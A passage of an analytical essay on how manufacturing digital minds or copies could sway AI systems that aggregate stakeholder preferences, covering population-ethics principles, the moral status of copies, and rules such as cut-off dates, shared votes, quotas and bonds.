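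Tarsney and Thomas also work out how large the background has to be. Suppose X and Y are two groups the system could create, with x and y members. Let V(X) and V(Y) be their critical-level scores when c is the background's mean, and suppose V(X) is higher. The average principle will favour X once the background has more than

(x × V(Y) − y × V(X)) / (V(X) − V(Y))

members. This number can be surprisingly small. Suppose X is a thousand people at 0.3 and Y is a hundred people at 0.9. If nobody else exists, the average principle prefers the hundred. If the background consists of beings with a utility of 0, V(X) is 300 and V(Y) is 90, so the formula gives 60,000/210, or about 285.7. With 286 such beings, the average principle prefers the thousand people at 0.3. Tarsney and Thomas call this kind of result Repugnant Addition.

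A large existing population of satisfied beings has the opposite effect. If someone builds a million beings that want a button pressed and then presses it, the average utility is close to 1. A system that maximizes average utility will then count almost every human birth as a loss, as would a system with the critical level c fixed near 1.

Several more complex principles are vulnerable too. Variable-value views give extra people less weight as the population grows, so they resemble the total principle for small populations and the average principle for large ones. Tarsney and Thomas prove that, with a large enough background population, these views also behave like a critical-level principle whose critical level is the background's mean utility. Some egalitarian principles come to resemble a weighted sum that favors the worse off, with weights that depend on how utility is distributed in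 the background.

One principle they examine ranks people from worst off to best off, multiplies their utilities by β, β², β³ and so on, where β is less than 1, and adds the results. Adding someone moves everyone better off one place later in the ranking, which shrinks their weights. If the background contains enough people at its highest utility, adding anyone below that utility lowers the total. With enough manufactured beings at a utility of 1, adding anyone less satisfied would therefore lower the total.

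A system with a fixed critical level c avoids all of this because its level does not change after the designer sets it. But independence covers only beings that a decision does not affect. If someone builds 900 beings and the system then decides how to divide electricity between them and the original people, the decision affects the new beings. They exist under every option, so c makes no difference to the result.

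### Preference data have no zero

All these calculations assume that the system can tell who is above c, but comparisons between options don't contain this information. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probabilities of a person's choices depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same number to all of that person's scores has no observable effect.

Suppose a being chooses having a button pressed over leaving it alone 95% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 3. The utilities in each row of this table fit its choices equally well:

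| Button pressed | Button left alone | Effect of creating the being and pressing the button, c = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | +2.5 |
| 103 | 100 | +102.5 |
| −97 | −100 | −97.5 |

Creating the being is a great improvement with the numbers in the second row and a disaster with those in the third, whether or not anyone ever presses the button.

The missing constant doesn't affect the ranking of options when the population is fixed, because adding 100 to Ann's utility adds 100 to the total under every option. But if Ann exists under only one option, only that option's total rises by 100, which has the same effect as lowering her critical level by 100. The choice of c therefore has little meaning until the designer also decides where zero is on each person's scale.

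The scale is also uncertain. If a program always chooses the same option, the lead that fits its choices has no upper limit. If a designer fits a separate model to each stakeholder and treats these leads as strength of preference, a simple program's preference about its button will appear stronger than any human preference.

The earlier examples avoided this problem by assigning 0 to each being's worst possible outcome and 1 to its best, which sets a zero and a scale by convention. But under this convention, a being that wants a button pressed gets a utility of 1 when someone presses it, whether its life is wonderful or contains no experience at all. A person at 0.6 might be thriving or miserable, depending on how good and how bad their life could have been.

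Blackorby and colleagues set zero welfare at a life that is as good for the person living it as a life without any experiences. This definition is clear but hard to apply. Arrhenius notes that theories of welfare disagree about which lives fall above zero. Someone who thinks only pleasure and pain matter would say that a life of a few happy days is worth living, while someone who thinks a good life needs other things as well might not. Asking people to compare their lives with never having been born wouldn't help if nobody gains or loses by being brought into existence.

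A designer could get some evidence by asking people when they would rather be unconscious than awake, as many would during surgery. Ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers include no such question. Even if they did, the answers would be weak evidence about a manufactured mind, because its builder could make it say that it would always rather be awake.

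## Do manufactured beings and their preferences deserve equal weight?

The claim that a being's welfare matters, so that it would be wrong to make it suffer, is different from the claim that it should have standing, so that its preferences help decide what an AI system aims for. A newborn baby's welfare matters as much as anyone's, but no country lets babies vote. Most arguments for treating digital minds as equals are about welfare, so giving those minds standing requires a further argument.

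A system that maximises satisfied preferences blurs the difference between counting a being's welfare and giving it a vote, because it measures welfare by preferences. Suppose someone builds minds that want a dam across a river. If their welfare consists in getting what they want, the dam benefits every one of them, and a system that counts their welfare in effect gives them votes on whether to build it. If their welfare depended on how they feel, the system could keep them comfortable without building the dam.

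A designer might try to separate the two by ignoring some preferences. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) imagines meeting a sick stranger and strongly hoping that the stranger recovers. If the stranger recovers without Parfit ever hearing of it, it is implausible that Parfit's own life has gone better. He therefore considers a theory that counts only desires about one's own life. On that theory, the dam does not benefit minds that merely want it to exist. But the theory does count a parent's desire to have been a successful parent, so a manufacturer could make the minds' desires count by putting them to work on the dam and making them want to succeed as dam builders.

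A vote doesn't guarantee a being's welfare either, because a being engineered to consent to mistreatment would vote for it. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn that a maker could engineer a mind's consent, even to misery. In their view, a mind's approval of its own creation is not enough to justify making it if it would probably suffer.

### The case for equal weight

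Bostrom and Shulman propose two principles about moral status, which a being has if it matters to some degree for its own sake. Under the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on silicon. Under the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, two such beings have the same moral status even if they came into existence in different ways.

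The ontogeny principle is relevant to manufactured stakeholders because they may differ from genuine ones only in how and why they came to exist. We already apply the principle to people. If a government encourages births to keep one group in the majority, the children still matter as much as any others, and they can vote when they grow up.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* also considers the argument that humans may have special privileges because communities may favour their own members, as states do when they spend more on their citizens than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar arguments, since discredited, to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals, and they ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They add that an appeal to social ties may not favour humans anyway, because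 someone may have closer ties to an AI assistant than to a stranger on the other side of the world.

The principles are weaker than their names suggest. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that the substrate principle applies only to beings with the same conscious experience. Someone who believes only biological neurons can produce consciousness can accept the principle and still deny that digital minds have any interests. Bostrom and Shulman reject that belief, but they need a separate argument against it. The principles also do little to establish how much minds unlike ours matter. They imply that a mind built to sway a vote matters as much as an identical one that arose by accident, but not that either matters as much as a human.

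Giving equal weight to everyone's welfare could deprive humans of what they need to survive, even if digital minds never voted. In an example from *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. When energy is scarce, a system that counts every month of life equally would give it to the digital minds, because the same energy would support 120 months of life instead of one. If a government divided a fixed budget equally among humans and a fast-growing digital population, each payment could fall below what a human needs to survive.

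*Questions about and Objections* replies that equal concern does not require equal payments. Many governments pay extra benefits to disabled people, who have greater needs, and few people think this is unfair. This is a good reply while the budget can cover everyone's needs, but someone who can keep adding claimants can exhaust any budget.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. This would produce almost as much total welfare as giving the minds everything. They think it might also be 90% as good for humans as having everything, because an economy run by digital minds would be so rich. *Questions about and Objections* objects that they don't explain the 90% figure, which presumably depends on people gaining little from further wealth once they are very well off.

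### An exception for mass-produced copies

Bostrom and Shulman think it is sometimes right to treat beings of equal moral status differently. A hospital may give a scarce treatment to a younger patient who will benefit more from it, and parents owe their own children more than they owe other people's. Similarly, they suggest, the law might limit the political power of copies made through illegal mass replication, to reduce the incentive to make them and limit the damage if someone does. They argue that once it is possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any given cause, we must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of minds.

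A being's origin could affect its vote without affecting its moral status. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* proposes testing whether this is fair by considering whether we would accept the same rule for humans. The test is useful because it sets aside what the minds are made of. If people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, societies would probably limit how fast they reproduced. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would probably change so that elections didn't go to whoever could afford the most clones, perhaps by making clones share their creator's vote.

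One objection to denying copies a full vote is that they would lose their say because of somebody else's crime, even though they have as much at stake as the original. But the existing voters are innocent too, and they would lose most of their influence if every copy had a full vote. Even without one, the copies would still have a claim to decent treatment.

A more practical problem is that the exception covers only illegal replication. A company that runs a million instances of a mind for paying customers may break no law and have no intention of influencing a vote. If each instance has standing, they still affect the result as much as illegal copies would.

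### Do identical copies count twice?

Some people doubt that exact copies are separate beings, or at least that each adds as much value as the original. Bostrom (2006) argues in *Quantity of experience* that two brains in identical states have two experiences rather than sharing one. If they shared one, copying a brain in severe pain would create no further pain, and torturing someone might do no harm if a brain in the same state existed elsewhere. Bostrom thinks the universe is probably infinite, in which case chance produces every possible brain state somewhere. If identical brains shared an experience, nobody could then cause any new pain, which he finds absurd.

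He also argues that if identical brains shared one experience, we could no longer learn from observation. In an infinite universe, some observers who measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang get the wrong answer. Our reading of 2.7 kelvin is good evidence because accurate readings are far more common than inaccurate ones. But if experiences were shared, each possible experience would occur only once, so accurate readings would be no more common than mistakes.

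Wei Dai's post *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* describes a case that points the other way. Suppose our world is a simulation, and 100 identical copies of it are running in lockstep. The operators are short of money and have two options:

- Shut down 99 copies and keep one running.
- Take a gamble with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all.

The expected number of surviving copies is one in both cases, so the options are equally good if every copy has full value. Dai would rather keep one copy for certain, and guesses most people would agree. If n copies are worth f(n), this preference means f(1) > 0.01 × f(100), so a hundred copies are worth less than a hundred times as much as one.

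A commenter replied that our intuitions may be unreliable here because they evolved in a world where nobody could copy people. The commenter also asked what we would think if someone else were certain to keep another 50 copies running. The gamble then seems much less objectionable, which suggests that people mainly want their world to survive in some form. Another commenter accepted that copies add little even when they suffer, and saw no difference between torturing one mind and torturing fifty identical ones, which is harder to believe.

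Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* proposes that two versions of your brain deserve equal moral weight if you can't tell from the inside which one you are. This is plausible, but it only compares the copies with each other. It would hold whether each copy counted in full or only half.

Discounting identical copies would do little to stop anyone from manufacturing stakeholders. Dai's puzzle concerns copies that stay identical, but copies diverge as soon as they receive different inputs, so a manufacturer could avoid the discount by showing each copy a different picture.

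If Bostrom is right, a small physical change could be enough to duplicate an experience. He imagines a computer that runs a conscious mind, and splits every wire and component lengthwise with a thin sheet of insulation. This leaves two computers running the same program and, in his view, two streams of experience. He argues that partial insulation can even produce a fractional number of experiences. If each stream of experience got one vote, the result would therefore depend on the wiring, even when the mind's behaviour had not changed.

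### People who are about to split

Some philosophical theories count a person who is going to be copied as many people even before the copying. The philosopher David Lewis held that if one person splits into two, there were two people all along, who shared a body until the split. Briggs and Nolan, in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, show what can follow if we combine this view with the aim of maximising everyone's total well-being.

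Suppose six people are dividing a six-slice pie. A first slice gives anyone 32 units of enjoyment, a second adds 16, a third 8, and so on, so a whole pie gives 63. Next week, doctors will split one of the six into a hundred people. By Lewis's count, those hundred people already share her body. Compared with one slice each, giving her the whole pie takes 32 units from each of the other five, or 160 in total, and adds 31 for each of the hundred, or 3,100 in total. Total enjoyment is therefore highest if she gets the whole pie, even if she will have digested and forgotten it before the split. A value-learning system that counted people this way would give someone with a credible appointment to be copied as much weight as all the copies together.

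In Briggs and Nolan's other case, a machine splits a person into two people who live in chronic pain. Suppose each has a life 51% as good as the original person would have had. A life worth 100 becomes two lives worth 51, for a total of 102. After ten rounds there are 1,024 people with lives worth about 0.12 each, and the total is about 122. A system that maximises the total would keep splitting them, although every one of them would have been better off if nobody had used the machine.

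Briggs and Nolan think the most promising remedy is to add up well-being over stages of people's lives instead of over whole people. The woman at the table then counts once until she splits. Some philosophers object that the order of events in a life matters, since a life that improves from a wretched childhood to a contented old age seems better than the same life in reverse. Briggs and Nolan reply that this intuition may be mistaken, or that how well a stage goes may depend partly on what comes later. Their remedy keeps copies from being counted before they exist, but once the hundred exist, each one counts separately.

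Splitting also causes trouble for the person-affecting views described earlier, which count only people who exist whatever the system chooses. Thornley observes in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* that whether someone counts can depend on how we answer questions about personal identity. If we treat each copy as a continuation of the original, a system might be able to get its new beings counted by copying an existing person instead of building minds from scratch.

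### Preferences made to order

William James, quoted at the front of the collection *Preferences*, asked of any creature's demand, however slight, "Ought it not, for its own sole sake, to be satisfied?" He thought the only possible reason not to satisfy it was another creature's conflicting demand. On that view, a mind that wants someone to press a red button has a claim on us, and it makes no difference that an engineer chose what it would want.

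One response is to exclude preferences that seem pointless. Parfit discusses a man, invented by John Rawls, who could do important mathematics but would rather count blades of grass. Perhaps satisfying that preference doesn't benefit him. But *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues that such filters would be easy to pass. If a preference must come with real emotion, or if its owner must endorse having it, an engineer could add the emotion or the endorsement. If only familiar human goods such as friendship and achievement count, a mind in a virtual world could have close equivalents using few resources.

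Parfit gives an example of a preference that someone else creates. Suppose I inject you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The dose is neither pleasant nor painful, and I give you a lifetime's supply. If your life goes better the more your desires are satisfied, I have done you a great favour, which Parfit finds implausible.

He considers ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have, but this would mean ignoring the desire of someone in agony for it to stop, since they would prefer not to have that desire. He instead counts only global preferences, which are about one's life as a whole or a substantial part of it. For example, a global preference not to be an addict already takes the morning cravings into account.

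This protects existing people from having their desires altered, but it doesn't help much with a new mind. You had a life before the injection and can regret the change. But the builder of the button-wanting mind can give it a global preference for exactly the life it has.

### Preferences as debts

The philosopher Peter Singer has compared preferences to debts, as McMahan explains in *Are animals* (2025). On what Singer calls the debit view, creating a preference opens a debt, and satisfying it only cancels the debt. We don't make ourselves thirsty, for example, just because there is plenty of water to drink. *empty universe* (2011) gives the example of someone who tricks you into craving marshmallows and then feeds you as many as you like, which leaves you no better off than before.

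In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) defends a similar view, which he calls antifrustrationism. He argues that, other things being equal, a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference. In one of his examples, someone paints a tree beside the Sydney Opera House red, then gives Kate a pill that makes her want the tree to be red, and it is hard to see how this does her any good.

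On the scale from 0 to 1 used in earlier sections, a person with a utility of u has a remaining debt of 1 − u. Minimising the total debt is therefore the same as maximising the sum of u − 1, which is the critical-level score with c = 1. In the running example, the hundred people at 0.6 have a total debt of 40. The 900 satisfied beings would have no debt, but building them would lower the original people to 0.51 and raise the total debt to 49, so the system would not build them.

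The debit view also shares the drawbacks of that critical level, such as counting an ordinary birth as a loss. As *empty universe* recounts, the view would rank a universe without sentient life above one full of happy sheep, which made Singer uncomfortable. He therefore gives independent value to things like happiness, which can make a life worth creating even if some of its preferences go unsatisfied.

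McMahan argues that this addition creates a dilemma for Singer, who wants to show that it is wrong to kill a person and create an equally happy replacement. If happiness can outweigh unsatisfied preferences, then the happiness of enough new people can outweigh one person's wish to go on living, and replacement becomes acceptable again. If happiness can never outweigh them, it is wrong to create anyone who will have even one unsatisfied preference. A National Humanities Center (2011) page defending the debit view accepts that credits can outweigh debits, but holds that creating someone with an equally good life is not enough to balance a killing. Creating many new lives could still be enough. An AI system that followed Singer's combined view might stop building minds that want a button pressed and build blissful ones instead.

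McMahan's more basic objection is that if satisfying a desire only returns us to neutral, satisfying desires can never make a life good. He grants that satisfying thirst only returns us to neutral, but denies this of desires that give us a reason to go on living, such as the desire to finish a book or see one's children grow up. He argues that acquiring and fulfilling such desires makes a life better, so creating someone who will have and fulfil them must be good too. If he is right, a manufacturer could do good just by building minds that will have ambitions and fulfil them.

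Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, gives reasons for and against Fehige's position. In its favour, changing what people want to match what they already have can seem like cheating. Against it, we seem to benefit a friend by introducing them to a hobby they come to love. It also seems bad for a newborn or a carefree teenager to die, even though they may have no desires about the distant future. And if giving someone a frustrated desire harms them, it is natural to think that giving them a satisfied one benefits them. Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, considers four principles for adding up a person's desires. Three imply that creating and satisfying new desires is good for that person, and he finds the fourth implausible on other grounds.

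Dietz's most useful point here is that satisfying a new desire may benefit someone even if acquiring it did not. Suppose a hypnotist makes a woman want a copy of *The Song of Roland*. The hypnosis may not have benefited her, but it seems hard to deny that giving her the book now would. A bystander who knows about the hypnosis in advance but can't prevent it also seems to benefit her by ordering the book early.

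This greatly limits the debit view as a defence. Treating preferences as debts removes a system's incentive to create satisfied beings, but it doesn't stop anyone else from gaining influence by creating unsatisfied ones. Suppose an outsider creates 900 minds that want the dam, and building it would lower the utility of each of the 100 original people by 0.5. Once the minds exist, leaving the river alone leaves a debt of 900, while building the dam adds a debt of only 50, so the system builds it. If the system knows that the minds are coming and can't stop them, it may even have reason to start construction before they exist.

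### How many digital minds, and should they be legal persons?

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, forecasts how many digital minds there may be. It counts AI systems that show enough of certain outward traits, such as stable goals, a consistent personality and an ability to learn, whether or not they are conscious. It uses two forecasting methods, one based on what people might want to use such systems for and the other on the expected supply of AI chips.

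| Year | Based on uses, middle estimate | Based on uses, high estimate | Based on chips, moderate scenario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 20 billion | 532 million |
| 2045 | 874 million | 63 billion | 2.2 billion |

The high estimate for 2030 is about 470 times the middle one, so these numbers are little more than educated guesses. Shiller expects demand to be the main limit on the number of digital minds, because they use only 0.01% of AI computing capacity in the moderate chip scenario. But someone who created digital minds to gain votes would have no reason to stop once consumer demand for virtual friends was met.

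The totals also depend on what counts as one mind. If a single model on one cluster of chips talks to a hundred people as a hundred different friends, Shiller counts a hundred minds. Counting this way is reasonable for measuring social impact, but a voting rule based on it would let a company gain votes by signing up customers. Shiller also thinks current AI systems have moral status only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems meet those theories' requirements in a way that isn't obvious.

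Making digital minds legal persons, with their own rights and duties, could obscure who is responsible for what they do. The people who build and run a system could blame it for harm they caused.

This worry does not depend on whether AI systems can suffer, so even someone who is sure they can suffer might share it. If a company's million copies won a vote to build the dam, the company could say that the voters wanted it, even though it had chosen their preferences. But denying the copies all rights would leave them with no legal protection of their own if they could suffer. The law could instead protect their welfare without giving them a vote, as it already does for children.

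## Can the list of stakeholders be closed, or voting power be rationed?

Children get a vote when they grow up, and a digital mind might fairly ask when it will get one. Bostrom and Shulman see a choice between changing one-person-one-vote and regulating the creation of minds. They compare the freedom to reproduce with the freedom of speech, which campaign finance laws already restrict for billionaires. But they don't settle on particular rules, and manufacturers could exploit each of the obvious candidates.

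### A cut-off date

The simplest rule is to close the list on a fixed date and give no vote to anyone who arrives later. Coherent extrapolated volition, as Arbital describes it, works much like this because it includes only the people alive at the time.

If the list's closing date is known in advance, a company that wants influence has a reason to rush to make copies before then. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* points out that digital populations could go through centuries' worth of human population growth in a fraction of a lifetime, so even short notice might be enough. A date in the past avoids the rush, since nobody can go back and add people. But somebody still has to choose the date, and a company that has already made a million minds will argue for one recent enough to include them.

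Closing the list also doesn't stop people from removing names. Suppose 60 people oppose a plan and 40 support it. Someone who can't add 21 supporters can get the same one-vote majority by killing 21 opponents.

Baum imagines two countries, one that invests in AI research and one that invests in weapons. The first builds a powerful AI system that follows the values of all living humans. The second then kills everyone in the first, and the system adopts the killers' values. Baum thinks that laws against murder would usually prevent this, and that states would rarely kill on such a scale just to influence an AI system, though a sufficiently powerful system might be an exception. The attackers could also miscalculate and destroy themselves. Countries considered nuclear war for decades before anyone discovered nuclear winter, and they might have made this mistake.

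A rule that gives standing to the living does not prohibit this. Baum observes that the dead no longer have standing, so the system still counts exactly the right people under that rule. Any objection has to come from the law or from another ethical theory.

A designer could remove the incentive to kill by keeping people on the list after they die, provided the system already had a good record of what they wanted. Arbital leaves out the dead, partly because people can agree on "everyone alive" as a simple boundary, and partly because the living can choose to include the dead if that seems fair. Baum argues that Indigenous peoples would probably be a much larger share of humanity today if not for genocide, and that they tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations. Any recent cut-off date would leave the effects of earlier violence uncorrected.

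### The Curley effect

Driving people away can work as well as killing them. *The Curley Effect* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2005) names this strategy after James Michael Curley, who was mayor of Boston four times in the first half of the twentieth century. Curley's supporters were mostly poor and Irish, and his opponents were mostly richer and of English descent. When a British officer asked to recruit in Boston during the First World War, Curley replied, "Take every damn one of them." He also insulted his opponents in speeches, and he spent public money on his supporters' neighbourhoods while neglecting those of his opponents.

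In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a leader taxes one group and gives the money, minus some waste, to the leader's own group. Some of the taxed people then leave. A small tax raises the leader's share of the vote if enough of them leave, people vote strongly along group lines, and the waste is small enough.

For example, suppose a city has two groups of 50 people, and the mayor gets 90% of the votes in the first and 10% in the second, or 50% overall. The mayor's policies drive out 20 opponents from the second group and make everyone else poorer, so support falls to 85% in the first group and 5% in the second. The mayor now gets 44 votes out of 80, or 55%, even though support has fallen in both groups.

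The model contradicts two common assumptions about good government. Leaders who plan far ahead may do more harm, because driving out enough opponents takes years. And if people can leave easily, a bad leader has more reason to drive them out. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest this is one reason New York's mayors did not copy Curley. New York covered 303 square miles and Boston only 48, so it was much harder to move out of New York and still commute to work.

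Boston's population grew by 19.5% between 1910 and 1950, compared with 39.3% for Massachusetts as a whole. This fits the model, but streetcars and cars were helping richer people move to the suburbs anyway, so it is hard to say how much of the difference Curley caused.

A worldwide list would be safe from this strategy because people who move away stay on it, but a list of a chatbot's current users would not be. A company could make its service unpleasant for users it disagreed with, wait for them to cancel, and train the chatbot on the preferences of those who stayed.

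### Relying on other people's concern

If the list closes on a cut-off date, people created later affect the result only if people on the list care about them. Arbital defends this arrangement for other mammals. Giving them a say from the start might lock in a mistake, since their wishes could be very strange and they might outvote humans. If they ought to have a say, humans who had thought it through would choose to give them one. The same argument applies to manufactured minds, and under this arrangement nobody gains a vote just by making a mind.

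But the people on the list may not care about those left off it. Arbital considers the possibility that 90% of humanity, even after ideal reflection, would want a world in which they had rights themselves but could create artificial people and hurt them. As a safeguard, it suggests letting the project's contributors approve or reject the result, judged by what they too would want after reflection. If they reject it, the system tries again, leaving out any part of a person's extrapolated wishes that would ignore everyone else's welfare if given the power. If they reject that result too, the system shuts down.

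This might protect the artificial people, but it gives the project's contributors a veto that nobody else has. Arbital would weight contributors by how much they contributed, so someone could gain more influence by funding the project instead of making minds.

Relying on the concern of people on the list also gives manufacturers an indirect way to influence the vote. They could build minds that those people find very easy to love, and the people might then vote for whatever the minds wanted.

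### Sharing one vote

A designer could instead let the list of stakeholders grow but hold the total number of votes constant. If a person with one vote makes k copies, she and the copies each get 1/(k + 1) of a vote. Together they have (k + 1) × 1/(k + 1) = 1 vote, as before.

In the earlier example of 70 voters for A and 30 for B, 41 copies of a B supporter were enough to make B win under plurality. With sharing, the supporter and her copies cast 42 ballots worth 1/42 each, so B still has 30 votes. Under any scoring rule, the copies leave the totals unchanged if they vote as she would have. Under random dictatorship, the group has the same chance of being picked as she had alone if each member's chance is proportional to their share.

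Sharing a vote among stakeholders doesn't help under rules that let one stakeholder block a decision. If any objection is enough to keep the default, someone with 1/42 of a vote can still block a change. Maximin has the same problem because it picks the option that is best for the worst-off stakeholder, however small that stakeholder's share.

A reasonable moral case can be made for having close copies share a vote. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related instances of an AI might have collective rights and responsibilities, because they may have more in common with each other than a person does with her much younger self. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* leaves open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. If it is the same person, giving all the copies one vote between them follows from one-person-one-vote.

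The rule gives less satisfactory results in other cases:

| What happens | Maker's side before | Maker's side after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A voter makes 9 copies of herself | 1 | 1 |
| A voter builds 9 new minds that agree with her | 1 | 1 |
| A company with no vote builds 9 minds | 0 | 0 |
| The company pays an opponent to register as the maker of its 9 minds | 0 | 0.9 |
| A couple have two children who agree with them | 2 | 4 |

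A voter gains no advantage by designing new minds if they have to share her vote, even though they aren't copies of anyone. But this rule requires identifying who made them, which is harder than identifying the original of a copy because thousands of people may have worked on a design.

Companies and states have no vote to share, so strictly speaking their creations get no vote. This removes the incentive to make them to gain votes, but it also means that a million thoughtful, independent minds would have no say because a company built them. If the law instead gives each new design one vote to share among its copies, companies will make many slightly different designs.

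The company could also pay people to register as makers of its minds. In the table, a voter who opposes the company keeps a tenth of her vote and the company's nine minds get the rest. Ordinary vote-buying is risky because the ballot is secret, so the buyer can't check how the seller voted. The company doesn't need to check, because it built the minds that cast the votes.

Landowners in England used a similar trick. Before 1832, a man could vote in a county election if he owned freehold land worth forty shillings a year. A large landowner had one vote, but he could transfer forty-shilling pieces of his land to people who would vote as he wished. Critics called these people "faggot voters". In 1696 Parliament declared such transfers void and allowed only one vote per house, which amounts to fixing the total number of votes. Many landowners had their nominees privately agree to return the land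 after the election, so in 1711 Parliament cancelled those agreements and let the nominees keep the land. The practice still survived into the nineteenth century.

The 1711 law was clever because it gave each nominee a reason to betray the landowner and keep the land. It would be much less effective against manufactured minds, since their maker could build them to want to give the land back.

Another problem is that copies can diverge from the original. After twenty years of separate lives, ten copies of a woman may disagree about everything, yet each still has only a fraction of a vote. If each copies herself, that fraction halves, and after ten rounds of doubling it is about a thousandth of its original size. The law could restore a full vote to any copy that became different enough, but makers would respond by varying traits they don't care about, as they could under a similarity discount.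 Requiring copies to disagree with their maker about politics would be harder to evade, but whoever wrote the requirement would in effect be choosing how the copies voted.

Sharing also requires a rule for what happens to a copy's share when the copy dies. If the share passes to the surviving copies, each of them gains by deleting the others. If it disappears, the group's opponents gain by deleting copies.

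Human children get a full vote without reducing their parents' voting power. If children had to share their parents' votes, people from large families would have less say than only children, which seems plainly unfair. A better reason for treating copies differently is that children take many years to grow up, parents can raise only a few, and nobody can be sure how they will vote. This reason concerns how quickly and reliably minds reproduce, so it is compatible with the principle that origin does not affect moral status. It also implies that a digital mind that developed slowly and unpredictably should get a full vote, as a human child does.

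### Waiting periods, quotas and bonds

A waiting period would stop someone from making a thousand copies just before a vote and deleting them the next day, but it would only delay a manufacturer who plans ahead. The manufacturer can design minds whose loyalties stay fixed during the wait, whereas a child may change her mind many times in the eighteen years before she can vote.

It is also unclear whether a voting age should be measured in calendar time or in the time a mind experiences. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* predicts that digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than humans. At a thousand times human speed, a mind would experience eighteen years in under a week. If the law instead required eighteen calendar years, a maker could leave the mind switched off for most of that time at almost no cost. Requiring both would prevent these workarounds, but a mind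 that ran continuously at a thousand times human speed would experience 18,000 years before its first vote. Many digital minds might never vote, because their owners would replace them with newer versions long before the eighteen calendar years were up.

A quota limits the number of new voters directly. Suppose the electorate may grow by 1% a year, and one maker gets every new place. The newcomers would take 70 years to outnumber the original voters, or eight years if the limit were 10%. Close decisions are less secure. With 100 original voters and a 1% limit, the newcomers could overturn a majority of 51 to 49 in three years.

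A designer could divide the quota equally among existing voters so that no single maker could take every place. Those voters might then sell their places, so preventing this would require a legal ban on sales and a way to detect secret ones.

Bostrom and Shulman give other reasons to regulate reproduction. New claimants would strain a basic income. Companies and states may also lack the affection that leads most parents to care for their children, so without regulation they might create minds with bad lives. These reasons would justify some limits even if digital minds never voted.

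Enforcing the limits would be intrusive, because a private computer could hold an illegal population of digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman think society would need to be able to govern any hardware capable of running them. To protect privacy, they suggest a digital inspector that searches a computer, reports whether it has found a crime and then discards its memory of everything else. Limits in one country would also do little to protect a worldwide list of stakeholders if another country let its companies make as many minds as they liked.

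A reproduction bond would require anyone who makes a mind to deposit money, which they would lose if they broke certain conditions. This could protect welfare well, since the conditions could require decent treatment. Conditions that protect votes are harder to find, because the state would have to abolish the secret ballot to confiscate a deposit over how a mind voted.

Without such a condition, a bond is a price for extra votes. At 5% annual interest, a refundable $10,000 deposit costs the maker $500 a year in lost interest for each mind. The 41 copies in the plurality example would cost $20,500 a year, which is very little for a company with a large stake in the result. A deposit high enough to deter the company would also stop poorer people from making even one copy.

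Punishing the minds may not work either. Bostrom and Shulman note that a maker could create minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a common goal, and that the threat of personal punishment would not deter such minds. They suggest that the law might have to act against the makers or against the goal.

### Letting existing members choose

Existing stakeholders could vote on each newcomer, as members of clubs and learned societies do. In *Voting for Voters*, Barberà, Maschler and Shalev (2001) model a society that lasts for a fixed number of periods. At the start of each period, members vote for as many candidates as they like. One vote is enough to admit a candidate, who then stays until the end and can vote in later periods. In the simplest version, each member regards each other person as either a friend, whose company is worth 1 per period, or an enemy, whose company is worth slightly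 less than −1.

If there were only one election, members would simply admit their friends. With later elections, they also have to consider whom those friends will admit. In one example, three founders, whom we can call Ana, Ben and Cleo, have one, two and four friends among the candidates. Those friends have friends of their own, whom all three founders dislike. The society lasts for two periods, and the table ignores the small extra dislike of enemies:

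| Founder | Friends | Score if everyone admits friends at once | Score if everyone waits until period two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 1 | −14 | −5 |
| Ben | 2 | −10 | −3 |
| Cleo | 4 | −2 | 1 |

Cleo gains by admitting her four friends immediately, even though they will bring in three of her enemies. Ben's friends would have admitted some of those enemies, so Ben now has little reason to wait. Once Ben has admitted his friends, Ana has no reason to wait either. All three end up worse off than if they had all waited.

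Members could enforce an agreement to wait by threatening to admit every remaining candidate if anyone broke it. Barberà and colleagues doubt that members would always believe this threat, because carrying it out could destroy the society. They also remark that members can usually find as many common enemies as they want, and members who could manufacture minds could also manufacture those enemies.

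A member may even do best by admitting an enemy. In another example, a founder has five friends, each with a protégé whom the founder dislikes. All the protégés want to admit Max, who wants to admit Nell, and nobody likes anyone else. The society lasts four periods. If the founder admits only the five friends at the start, they bring in their protégés in the next period. The friends aren't worried that Max will follow soon, because the protégés dislike Nell and will keep Max out until the last period so that he can't admit her.

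If the founder admits Nell at the start, the protégés no longer have a reason to keep Max out. The founder's friends dislike Max, so they wait until the last period to admit their protégés. The founder scores about 11 this way, compared with about 4 for admitting only the friends.

In all these examples, members hesitate because a friend's friends may be enemies. Barberà and colleagues show that if a friend's friends are always friends too, members can admit all their friends at once without worrying about whom those friends will admit. Copies of a member, or minds built to share the member's loyalties, would meet this condition. This suggests that members in the model would be more cautious about independent-minded newcomers than about manufactured ones, the reverse of what a designer would want.

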